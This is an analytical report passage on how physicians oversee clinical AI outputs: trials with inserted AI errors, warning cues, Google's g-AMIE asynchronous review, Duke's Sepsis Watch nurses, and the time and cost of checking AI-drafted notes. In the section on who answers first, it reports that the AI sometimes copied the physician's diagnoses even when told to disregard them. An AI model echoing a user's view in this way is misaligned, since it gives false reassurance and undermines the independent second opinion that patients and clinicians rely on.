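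If good advice adds 27.5 points in each case, then losing it in half the cases would lower the average by nearly 14 points. That is almost the whole effect in the *NEJM AI* trial, even if the errors misled nobody. The comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and may have used different cases. The errors very likely did mislead some physicians, but the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it is weaker evidence that bad advice is worse than none.

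### Whether training helps physicians use good advice

The training is a plausible but unproven explanation for the large 27.5-point gain. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no benefit from giving physicians a language model. The 50 physicians in the trial had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians using conventional resources. One proposed explanation was that the physicians who had the model didn't know how to prompt it well.

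Physicians in the earlier trial gained almost nothing from AI, while AI-trained physicians in Pakistan gained a great deal. Training wasn't the only difference between the trials, because the physicians in Pakistan also had far more room to improve. Without AI, they scored 42.6%, compared with 74% in the earlier trial. Both groups in Pakistan were trained and differed in their access to the model, so the trial shows that the model helped trained physicians, but not whether it would have helped them less without the training.

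The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than trained physicians using it. The physicians must sometimes have ignored its good advice, failed to ask for it, or replaced it with something worse.

Better software may do some of what people hope training will do. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, tested a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. They recruited 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, and used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. The physicians saw a short demonstration and heard that the system could make mistakes, but took no course.

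The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The system then showed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each suggested diagnosis, and the physician could discuss the case with it. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own answer scored 82%. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%.

This is decent evidence that physicians can get more from a language model without 20 hours of lessons. Prior experience may also have helped, since only 8% of these participants were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. But the researchers inserted no errors, so the trial measured how well physicians used advice that was mostly good. The AI alone averaged 87%, so a physician who copied everything would have done well.

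The trial still gives some idea of the harm. Among physicians who saw the AI's answer second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. A few errors also occurred naturally. In one case, the AI claimed that a patient had a fever at 99.6°F, which is below the usual threshold, and the physician corrected it. That error was easy to catch because the case description gave the correct number, whereas Joan Pratt's physician had no such number to compare with her draft note.

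### Who should answer first

In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians who saw the AI's answer first did about as well overall as those who answered before seeing it, and they scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This complicates the case for having physicians answer first, which should make a wrong suggestion less likely to anchor them.

Part of the reason may be that the AI copied the physicians. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the sampled cases when the AI answered second, after seeing them, but in only 3% when it answered first. The overlap in the AI-first cases also depends on what the physicians wrote after seeing the AI's list, but the transcripts suggested that the physician's answer sometimes influenced the AI even when it was told to disregard that answer.

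A second opinion is much less useful if it is biased toward agreeing with the first. A physician who tells the software that they suspect pneumonia may get pneumonia back and feel more certain. The simple solution is to have the physician answer before seeing the software's answer, and to keep the physician's answer out of the software's input. The hospital would have to build this into the software, since a busy physician can't be expected to open two windows and compare them.

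This arrangement might raise the catch rate, because the physician could examine an output more closely when there was a disagreement. It would not help when the same faulty note misled both, as could have happened in Joan's case.

### Warning cues

Another approach is to warn the physician about particular outputs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted significant errors into three of the recommendations. The physicians needed less AI training than those in the *NEJM AI* trial. The minimum was ten hours of training on language models, according to the registry summary, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

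Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also received two kinds of warning. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, so that physicians would know roughly how far to trust it. The second was specific to the case and combined a numerical rating of the recommendation with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced the rating by averaging scores from three other language models from different families.

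The physicians with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or quite large. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a hospital can reduce the damage from bad advice, because both groups faced the same errors and only the warnings differed.

The score combines all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice and how much from trusting good advice. A hospital would need to know this because a red light on a correct recommendation could lead a physician to override it.

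This matters more when errors are rare. Suppose, using made-up rates, that the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark wrong recommendations. If only 2% are wrong, 14% of red lights do. Physicians who see about six false warnings for every real one will probably start to ignore them, as they might with deterioration alerts. The trial's high share of errors makes almost any warning look more reliable than it would be in a clinic.

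The other weakness is that the three models can make the same mistake. If all three had been given Joan's note and X-ray finding, they would probably have rated pneumonia a reasonable diagnosis, and her physician would have seen a green light. Warnings should work best on errors that another model can detect from the same information, such as a dose that doesn't fit the patient's kidney function.

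### What the trials compared

The trials differ in what they gave to one group and withheld from another:

| Physicians | Training in AI | What differed between the groups | Inserted errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, Goh and colleagues | No course reported | Language model or none | None reported | 76% with, 74% without |
| 70, Everett and colleagues | Short demonstration | AI first or second, compared with no AI | None | 85% and 82%, compared with 75% |
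| 60, Pakistan | Everyone | Language model or none | None reported | 71.4% with, 42.6% without |
| 44, *NEJM AI* trial | Everyone, 20 hours | Good advice or partly bad advice | 3 of 6 cases | 84.9% with good, 73.3% with partly bad |
| 72, warning-cue trial | Everyone, at least 10 hours | Warnings or none | 3 of 6 cases | 7.6 points higher with warnings |

None of these studies compared trained physicians with untrained ones, so they can't show whether training helps physicians use good advice or reject bad advice, although people cite them as evidence for both.

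The missing trial would be easy to design. Researchers would recruit 200 physicians, randomly assign half of them to take the course, and show everyone the same AI outputs, including some with errors. They would count the errors physicians caught separately from the correct outputs they wrongly overrode, because a course that only made physicians more suspicious would raise both. Retesting the physicians six months later would show whether the effect lasted. Hospitals are already paying for courses, so somebody should probably run this trial before hospitals buy many more.

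All five trials also used written cases. A physician reading a written case can't question the patient, order a test or wait to see what happens, and may not try as hard as with a real person. One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is mildly reassuring. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and the researchers found no systematic difference between notes by physicians who had its help and notes by physicians who didn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying its assessments wholesale. But they might have ignored it, and the analysis didn't count how many of its errors they caught.

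### What every physician would learn

People mean different things by AI literacy. Iyamu and colleagues define it as the ability to evaluate AI critically, interact with it and use it well in healthcare. For language models, this includes:

- knowing roughly how they work
- treating them as support and not as an authority
- writing suitable prompts
- checking the answers
- telling people when AI was involved, where that is appropriate

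They also stress that a physician should be able to explain to Joan why her readmission score is high, what it leaves out, and why the physician disagrees with it. The studies they reviewed rarely assessed this skill.

Their review found only 12 studies up to May 2025, ten of them on people still in training. Most measured AI literacy by asking participants to rate themselves. One common questionnaire has 12 items on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, each rated on a seven-point scale. Such a questionnaire can show whether people feel prepared, but there is good reason to doubt that the answers predict behaviour, because the radiologists who distrusted AI advice followed it anyway.

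A better test would give physicians real outputs and count the errors they catch, as Zhou and colleagues did with the general practice trainees. There is still little evidence on how to teach physicians to catch these errors. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, included 21 sources, of which only five were empirical studies or evaluations of models. Most of the others were reviews, conceptual papers or expert opinion.

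Practice with known errors is the most promising addition to a course. Gaube and colleagues suggest a calibration period in which physicians work through cases selected to reveal a system's strengths and weaknesses. A physician who has seen the X-ray software mistake fluid for pneumonia five times will probably recognise the mistake faster than one who has only heard that AI can be wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot for second-year medical students that follows a lecture on what AI can and can't do with a chatbot exercise.

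The training should also include habits that suit particular outputs. Joan's physician would have caught the mistake in her note by reading the drug list aloud to her before signing, even without understanding how a language model works. A hospital could teach that habit in five minutes. For a risk score, the useful habit might be asking whether the developers tested it on patients like this one. General lessons about bias and hallucination matter less if physicians never turn them into bedside habits.

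### Whether AI specialists would catch more

None of these studies compared trained AI reviewers with ordinary physicians on the same outputs, so they don't directly support the claim that AI specialists would be better at rejecting bad advice. Defenders of that claim sometimes cite the studies of radiologists, but those radiologists caught more errors because they knew more about the images. Someone with a fellowship in clinical AI who rarely reads mammograms might do no better than the inexperienced readers, who rated fewer than one in five mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

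AI specialists have a better chance of catching errors in risk scores, because they would know how a model such as Epic's for sepsis had performed at their own hospital. A fair test would therefore use several kinds of output. Researchers could give 50 draft notes, 50 image findings, 50 suggested diagnoses and 50 risk scores, with a few errors in each set, to treating physicians, AI specialists and experts in the relevant clinical field, allowing the same time for each output. AI specialists would probably do best on the risk scores and radiologists on the images. It is much harder to predict who would do best on the suggested diagnoses, and hospitals would most want to know that result.

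## Whether a reviewer can judge a patient they have not seen

Expertise only helps a reviewer who has the evidence. Specialist reviewers usually work from the record, so they see what someone typed, measured or photographed, but can't look at the patient or ask a question. This is a serious limitation when they review the diagnosis suggested for Joan Pratt, though it matters little for her chest X-ray.

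A remote reviewer can also finish one case before starting the next, and can cover several wards or clinics. Whether these advantages make up for the missing context depends on how much of the evidence is in the record and how easily the reviewer can get the rest from the patient or someone at the bedside.

### How g-AMIE splits a consultation

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a system in which the physician who makes the decision need never meet the patient. The system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE with "guardrails" that forbid individual medical advice. It may not tell patients what is probably wrong with them, or recommend a test, drug or referral. A consultation has five steps:

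1. The AI takes a history by text chat. It starts with broad questions about symptoms, past illnesses and drugs, then draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that help to tell them apart.
2. Before each reply goes out, a second AI agent checks it for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary.
3. The AI summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.
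4. The AI writes a note in the standard SOAP format, which covers the patient's account (subjective), measurements and examination findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message that gives the patient the diagnosis and plan.
5. An overseeing physician reads the case, edits the note and message, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

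The researchers call this *asynchronous oversight*. The physician can review the case at any time after the chat, but the patient gets no diagnosis until the physician approves one.

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen, or "clinician cockpit". It shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and two possible messages on the right. One is the AI's draft, and the other is a standard text for arranging a follow-up. The physician can edit everything except the transcript and the standard text.

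Putting the transcript beside the note is a very good idea, because on this screen the reviewer would see Joan's remark about running out of her diuretic next to the drug list that still included it. But the transcript helps only with what came up in the conversation. If the AI never asked whether she was still taking the diuretic, and she didn't mention it, the reviewer would have nothing to compare with the note.

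### Sixty scenarios with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 scripted cases. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two control groups had 20 clinicians each, who had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note and message.

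Twenty primary care physicians with more experience (a median of 12 years in practice) then oversaw the cases without knowing who or what had taken the history. Finally, 19 other physicians, who had the correct answer to each case, rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the chat | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
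| First-choice diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI model | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Overseeing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. Typing a consultation is slow, so the time saved compared with a spoken visit may be smaller.

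The trial also suggests that a remote reviewer who reads a long, careful interview may know more about the patient's history than a physician who took it in a hurry. Each script came with ten warning signs that an examiner would consider important to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64% of them, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40% and 52%. The researchers caution, though, that a good clinician wouldn't ask about every one.

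### What the acceptance rate leaves out

The overseers accepted g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios. As with Utah's prescription renewals, a high approval rate does not establish success, because a physician who approved everything would have accepted all 60.

Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts are wrong, and two reviewers each reject seven. The first rejects only wrong drafts, while the second picks seven at random. Both accept 93% of the drafts, but the first catches 70% of the wrong ones and the second catches an average of 7%.

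One direct reason for doubt is that the independent raters considered the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. In 26 scenarios (43.3%), they thought the overseer had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. The gap between 93.3% and 50% is too large to ignore, even though physicians often disagree about such things and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the overseers and raters may have had different uses for the note in mind.

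The edits cast just as much doubt on the idea that a physician's review makes the AI's work safer. They improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. In some of those 13, the physician was probably wrong to override the AI. g-AMIE's first choice was usually right, so an edit was often more likely to make the diagnosis worse than to improve it. The researchers mention this possible explanation and note that nobody had trained the overseers for the task.

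The overseers did better at adding advice about when to seek urgent care, and their edits tended to improve the follow-up plans. The researchers report that they also consistently corrected details the AI had misremembered or made up. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician can find that kind of mistake by reading the transcript, but improving a diagnosis may require evidence that nobody collected.

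### What an actor cannot show

The patients in the trial were played by actors, who lacked physical signs such as the swollen ankles of heart failure. The scripts gave them some findings to report, but the trial could not measure what a physician misses by not being able to examine a patient. In real practice, reviewers would probably lack important information in more than 6.7% of cases.

The overseers also had only two choices, and in interviews they said they wanted other ways to reach the patient. With Joan, the reviewer might only need to ask whether she is still taking her diuretic. Arranging a whole consultation for that would be wasteful, and a busy reviewer might approve the message instead. A button for sending the patient one question would be an easy improvement.

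The comparison with clinicians is weak evidence of how well they do their ordinary work. They had to take a history by typing, without telling the patient what they thought, and few physicians have ever practised that way. Medical schools often teach students to form and test diagnoses as they take the history, so the rule against sharing their thoughts may have disrupted the physicians' reasoning. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

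### Real patients in Boston

AMIE has since talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) invited patients with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic to chat with AMIE up to five days before their visit. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them later saw a clinician.

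This study did not test asynchronous oversight, because a physician watched every chat live over video, ready to interrupt, and AMIE gave patients possible diagnoses directly, to discuss at their appointments. The patients were also already due to see a clinician, so nobody had to decide on their care from a transcript.

The supervising physicians did not have to stop any chats. That is encouraging, but if 2% of such chats needed stopping, a sample of 100 would still have about a 13% chance of including none of them. The clinic had also excluded people who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint.

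The supervisors did speak to three patients about what had come up in the chat:

- They corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was in the future.
- They explained to one patient when to seek emergency care.
- They questioned another about symptoms, to rule out an emergency that the patient turned out not to have.

A physician reading the transcripts the next morning could have caught the wrong date and sent the advice about emergency care in a message, if the patient was still well enough to wait for it. The third case needed a prompt conversation with the patient. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the *Lancet* version of the study, counts one hallucination and five cases needing clarification, which is also a small number.

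AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated its lists about as highly as the clinicians' lists, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

The comparison favoured the clinicians, who had examined the patient, could read the medical record and had usually seen AMIE's transcript. Brodeur and colleagues think that AMIE's lack of context led it to keep more diagnoses open, which made its plans less economical. A physician working only from the transcript would probably have the same trouble, because a doctor who can't press on a patient's abdomen is more likely to order a scan.

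A clinic's record can also omit what the patient wants to talk about. Two patients had to leave the study during the chat because they turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern. In both cases, the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit.

Video could restore part of the examination. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a system that can see and hear the patient. In simulated visits, it guided patients through shoulder movements that can reveal a torn tendon and corrected one patient's inhaler technique. Experienced physicians did better, particularly at noticing critical warning signs and carrying out physical examinations. A remote reviewer could watch a recording of such a visit and see Joan struggle for breath, but couldn't listen to her lungs.

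### Nurses who call the bedside

A remote reviewer can judge a patient with help from the treating physician. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses monitored a model's alerts and telephoned the physicians treating the patients.

The model, Sepsis Watch, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, it uses vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and the patient's history to estimate the chance of sepsis within the next four hours. Duke's developers built it using data from 42,000 hospital stays. The hospital's emergency department has about 80,000 visits a year, and by Duke's definition, more than a fifth of the adults admitted through it develop sepsis.

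Duke's experience with an earlier alert system suggested that frontline staff, who were tired of alerts, might be the wrong people to receive more. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how the clinical team instead chose the rapid response nurses, who already helped with deteriorating patients elsewhere in the hospital. The nurses got a dashboard of the patients in the emergency department, and when the model flagged one, a nurse conferred with the attending physician at the bedside. According to Duke Health, they could then dismiss the alert, put the patient on a watch list or start treatment.

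In Duke's six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Together, that is roughly one patient every 70 minutes over 24 hours.

The nurse and the physician each had information the other lacked. Suppose the model flags a man with a fast pulse and a high level of lactate, an acid that often builds up in sepsis. The physician at the bedside knows that he has just had a seizure, which can cause both, and dismisses the alert. The model then flags a woman whose physician examined her before her blood tests came back and has since moved on to other patients. The nurse has seen the results and calls the physician, who goes back to her.

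The nurses' work continued after the call. US hospitals report to Medicare, the federal insurance programme, whether patients with sepsis get a "bundle" of steps on time, including blood cultures and antibiotics. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* describes nurses using the app to find and address missed steps as patients moved from the emergency department to a ward. A committee that included nurses and emergency physicians oversaw the pilot, and the developers revised the app in response to their comments.

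### Whether Sepsis Watch helped patients

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says the hospital has doubled its compliance with the three-hour bundle since the system's launch in November 2018. The review that gives the daily patient counts also credits the system with better compliance, but the percentages it quotes are from before the launch, when about 62% of patients received antibiotics within three hours and about 90% had blood cultures taken.

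Doubling compliance is a substantial improvement if the figure is right. But the figure comes from the developer, and it measures whether staff completed certain steps, not whether more patients survived. The nurses were also following up on those steps, so compliance might have risen even with a mediocre model. To separate the model's effect from the nurses', a hospital could give one group of nurses the model's alerts and another group a simple list of patients with abnormal vital signs, and have both groups make the same calls.

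Duke planned to study patient outcomes as well as compliance, and to interview nurses and physicians about how the system affected their decisions, according to the trial listing in Veeva's *implementation and evaluations of sepsis watch*. Researchers have also tested the model's predictions on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system, but that test did not measure the value of the telephone calls.

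A different sepsis model has somewhat better evidence on survival. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that fewer patients died after a hospital introduced it. This model also alerted nurses first, and they passed about 55% of the alerts to physicians. Patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics promptly, but the nurses may have passed on the most obvious cases, which might have been treated quickly anyway.

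The hospital chose nurses because they opened patients' charts often, while an emergency physician might have 15 to 20 patients at once. The result supports having a nurse filter alerts for a busy physician, but these nurses were already involved in the patients' care, so it doesn't show that a nurse could do this as well from another building.

### What can go wrong in the handover

A remote review helps only if its result reaches someone who can act on it in time. In Boston, research staff emailed AMIE's transcript and summary to the clinician before the visit, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read them. Some also found it inefficient to receive the material outside their usual preparation time, because they had to go over the same patient twice. When a junior doctor was seeing the patient, the transcript went to that doctor and not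 to the senior physician who would supervise the plan.

Better software would fix some of this, since the study's chatbot was separate from the clinic's record system. But a physician can overlook any written message, and the sender may not find out. A telephone call gets an answer but interrupts the physician, so it makes sense for an urgent problem like sepsis but is hardly justified for a clumsy sentence in a discharge letter.

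Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses call a nurse at the hospital first. This adds a step, but the hospital nurse can see the patient in person before anyone disturbs the physician.

What the reviewer says also matters. If a remote nurse calls to report only that Joan's score is high, the physician, who has heard about many high scores that meant nothing, may reasonably carry on with other work. The nurse could instead say that Joan's breathing rate has risen from 18 to 26 in two hours, that the chart doesn't explain why, and that someone needs to see whether she can finish a sentence. That gives the physician a reason to go and something to check.

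The reviewer also needs to hear back from the physician. If the physician dismisses the alert because Joan had just walked back from the bathroom, the nurse should record that. Otherwise, the nurse on the next shift may call about the same reading or assume that nobody has looked at Joan.

### Which outputs need the patient

A reviewer can check an output without seeing the patient if any two patients with identical records would need the same answer.

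The mistaken diabetes diagnosis in the AMA delegate's story is one such output, because the laboratory report was enough to refute it.

A reviewer can't judge Joan's suggested treatment without seeing the patient. Two women could have the same note, with the same diuretic on the drug list, when only one of them is taking it. If both are short of breath, the woman taking it may need a different treatment, while the other may just need to restart her tablets. Even an excellent reviewer can't tell them apart from the note alone.

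Most outputs have a part that a reviewer can check remotely and a part that someone has to check with the patient:

| Output | The record can show | The patient can show |
|---|---|---|
| Draft note | Whether it matches a recording or transcript of the visit | Whether the patient left something out |
| Image finding | Whether the marked area looks abnormal | Whether it explains the symptoms |
| Suggested diagnosis | Whether it fits the test results and the recorded history | Whether the examination supports it |
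| Suggested treatment | Whether the dose suits the patient's weight and kidney function | Whether the patient is taking the drugs listed and wants the treatment |
| Deterioration score | Whether the measurements behind it are correct and recent | Whether the patient looks ill |

A hospital can move some of the work into the middle column by keeping better records. A photograph of Joan's ankles, for example, would show the swelling. But someone has to know in advance what is worth recording.

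For a deterioration score, the evidence a remote reviewer can't see can also change within minutes. A breathing rate of 26 looks the same on a screen whether Joan has just come back from the bathroom or is too breathless to speak. A nurse at the bedside can see the difference, so the reviewer should call the nurse.

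## What each arrangement costs in time and money

A remote nurse's call to Joan Pratt's ward takes up two people's time, and her physician spends more time on each draft, score and image finding about her. A vendor's price does not include any of this staff time. The best measurements of it come from draft messages and notes, because record systems log when a clinician opens, changes and sends them.

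### Time spent on drafts

AI-drafted replies to patients seem to replace writing with reading. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without AI drafts at a San Diego health system. Physicians with the drafts spent 21.8% longer reading, but the time they took to reply did not change significantly.

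Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed 919 replies at a Dutch hospital, where clinicians could start from the AI's draft or from a blank page. These are the median times:

| How the clinician replied | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, keeping at least 10% of it | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
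| From the draft, keeping less than 10% | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Clinicians who used the AI draft saved 14 seconds of writing but spent 19 more seconds reading. Those who started from a draft but discarded most of it took the longest. The clinicians chose how to reply, so they may have answered the easier messages from scratch. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also reports inconsistent time savings.

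Notes are longer than messages, and AI saves more time on them. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 US clinicians in which those who adopted AI note-taking software spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. That figure should already account for most of the time spent correcting drafts, but it doesn't measure how carefully clinicians checked the drafts.

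*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the largest recent dataset, reports a median editing time of 93 seconds at a Swedish healthcare provider, with no significant decrease as clinicians gained experience. This figure doesn't capture the full review time, because the software measured only from the first change to the last and missed any reading before that. The study also excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Clinicians may have read some of these closely and found nothing wrong, but they may have accepted others unread, corrected them later in another program, or discarded them.

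Other estimates vary widely:

- In an orthopaedic office, physicians took 55 seconds to edit an AI note and 81 seconds to write one themselves, according to *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*.
- *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates, from average reading speed, that reading 248 notes would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each.
- *For the record*, a review, gives an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft in simulations.
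- In a network of emergency departments, clinicians who wrote notes both ways spent a median of 19.2 minutes actively editing AI-assisted notes and 18.4 minutes on ordinary ones, as *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports.

A randomised trial at a Japanese eye department suggests one reason for the variation. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) found that physicians who corrected AI drafts finished discharge summaries about 59 seconds faster than those who wrote from scratch, but took about 53 seconds longer over referrals. With only 17 physicians, chance could explain either difference. The pattern still makes sense, because a draft can't save much time on a document that takes little longer to write than to check, and a referral took roughly three minutes to write from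 scratch, compared with more than seven for a summary.

Some of the time saved may come from checking less. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health professionals said they checked an average of 70% of AI-written documents line by line, and those who trusted the AI more checked less completely. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* found that residents made over 20% fewer edits to AI summaries than to physicians' summaries, but that the edited AI versions contained slightly more made-up content, which a hospital would miss if it measured only time.

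### Errors in notes and advice

A low error rate per sentence can still produce many faulty notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues used 18 versions of their software to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and considered 44% of these major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also omitted relevant information from 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major.

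The notes averaged 29 sentences, so this is about one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three. One version of the software produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while a version with better instructions produced one. Even that version made ten major omissions, which are harder for a reviewer to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

*Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot in real clinics in which 11.5% of 356 notes contained hallucinations and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm.

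*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined advice GPT-4o gave during visits to 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The clinicians, mostly clinical officers (non-physicians who diagnose and prescribe), could press a button to get comments on their notes. Trained physicians later reviewed 1,469 of the responses and found hallucinated content in 3.4% and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% (115 responses).

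The clinicians fully or partly followed 67 of the harmful recommendations and did not act on the other 48. Those 48 (42%) may not all have been recognised as harmful, because the clinicians made no AI-prompted changes in 62% of all visits. They may also have followed the AI less often than the count of 67 suggests. Most of the recommendations rated as major concerns involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes, and in those cases the clinician may just have kept to an existing plan. The researchers' follow-up found no patients who had come to harm.

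The Kenyan clinics paid about half a US cent per visit for the model's answers. At a hypothetical $150 per physician hour, 30 seconds of review costs $1.25, or about 250 times as much. The half cent excludes engineering, security and monitoring, but the comparison shows that using a model safely can cost far more than the bill for its answers.

### A hospital with 10,000 outputs a day

Suppose a hospital has 500 physicians and its AI systems produce 10,000 outputs a day, 200 (2%) of which are wrong. All numbers in this example are invented.

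If the treating physicians review everything, each spends 10 minutes a day reviewing 20 outputs at 30 seconds each. They catch 20% of the errors, a little more than the junior clinicians did in the hallucination study.

Specialists take 90 seconds per output because they have to read the patient's record first, and they catch 50% of the errors. In the tiered arrangement, specialists review only the riskiest tenth of the outputs, which contains 60% of the errors.

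| Who reviews what | Hours a day | Errors caught | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating physicians, everything | 83 | 40 | 2.1 |
| Specialists, everything | 250 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Specialists, the riskiest tenth | 25 | 60 | 0.4 |

Specialists reviewing everything would have to catch 120 of the 200 errors, or 60%, to match the treating physicians' 2.1 hours per error. They take three times as long per output, so they need three times the catch rate.

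The specialists would still prevent many more errors, and whether that justifies the extra time depends on how much harm those errors do. The main obstacle is staffing. The 250 hours fill about 31 eight-hour shifts every day. If each specialist works 220 shifts a year, the hospital needs about 52 specialists, or about five if they review only the riskiest tenth.

Specialist reviewers may also cost less per hour. If the reviewers are nurses at $75 an hour and a physician's hour costs $150, each error caught costs about $188 with specialist reviewers and about $313 with treating physicians. Nurses might well catch half the errors in deterioration scores, but there is little reason to expect them to catch half the errors on X-rays.

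Tiered review does best here mostly because it sorts outputs by risk. If treating physicians reviewed the same riskiest tenth, they would spend about 8 hours and catch 24 errors, or 0.35 hours per error. Specialists take slightly longer per error but catch far more. If the sorting were no better than chance, that tenth would contain only 20 errors, and specialists would again need 2.5 hours per error caught.

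The tiered arrangement also leaves 140 errors in place, 80 of them in outputs that nobody reads. Extending specialist review to those outputs would take another 225 hours and catch 40 of the 80, or 5.6 hours for each error caught. That much time might be reasonable if the errors are missed tumours, but it would be hard to justify if they are only awkward wording.

Wrong overrides strengthen the case for reviewing fewer outputs. Suppose every reviewer spoils 1% of the correct outputs they review. Specialists who review everything would fix 100 outputs and spoil 98, while treating physicians would fix 40 and spoil 98. Specialists who review only the riskiest tenth would fix 60 and spoil about 9. Many of the spoiled outputs would do little harm, but a hospital should know how many to expect before it hires 52 people.

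### How long a specialist needs

The 90 seconds is the least certain value in the example. The closest figures come from a Korean hospital whose coding staff check records that ordinary rule-based software has flagged. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* gives the staff's own estimates. Most records took about one minute because the software displayed the relevant test results alongside the flag. Suspected kidney injury took 5 to 10 minutes because staff had to follow the laboratory results over time. A review of the whole record took 10 to 20 minutes.

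If specialists took one minute to review each of four in five AI outputs and five minutes for each of the rest, they would average 108 seconds per output and need 3 hours per error caught. If better software cut the average to 60 seconds, they would need 1.7 hours, less than the treating physicians need. A hospital that wants specialist review should therefore spend money on the review screen before it hires many reviewers.

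Some outputs would still be slow to review. A clinician quoted by Atiku and colleagues received an AI-written discharge summary that listed an unusual combination of painkillers without giving a reason for it. A reviewer who hadn't treated the patient would have to search the record for the reason, and might not find one. Physicians who oversaw g-AMIE saved time because they didn't interview the patient, so their savings aren't evidence that specialists could review ordinary outputs quickly.

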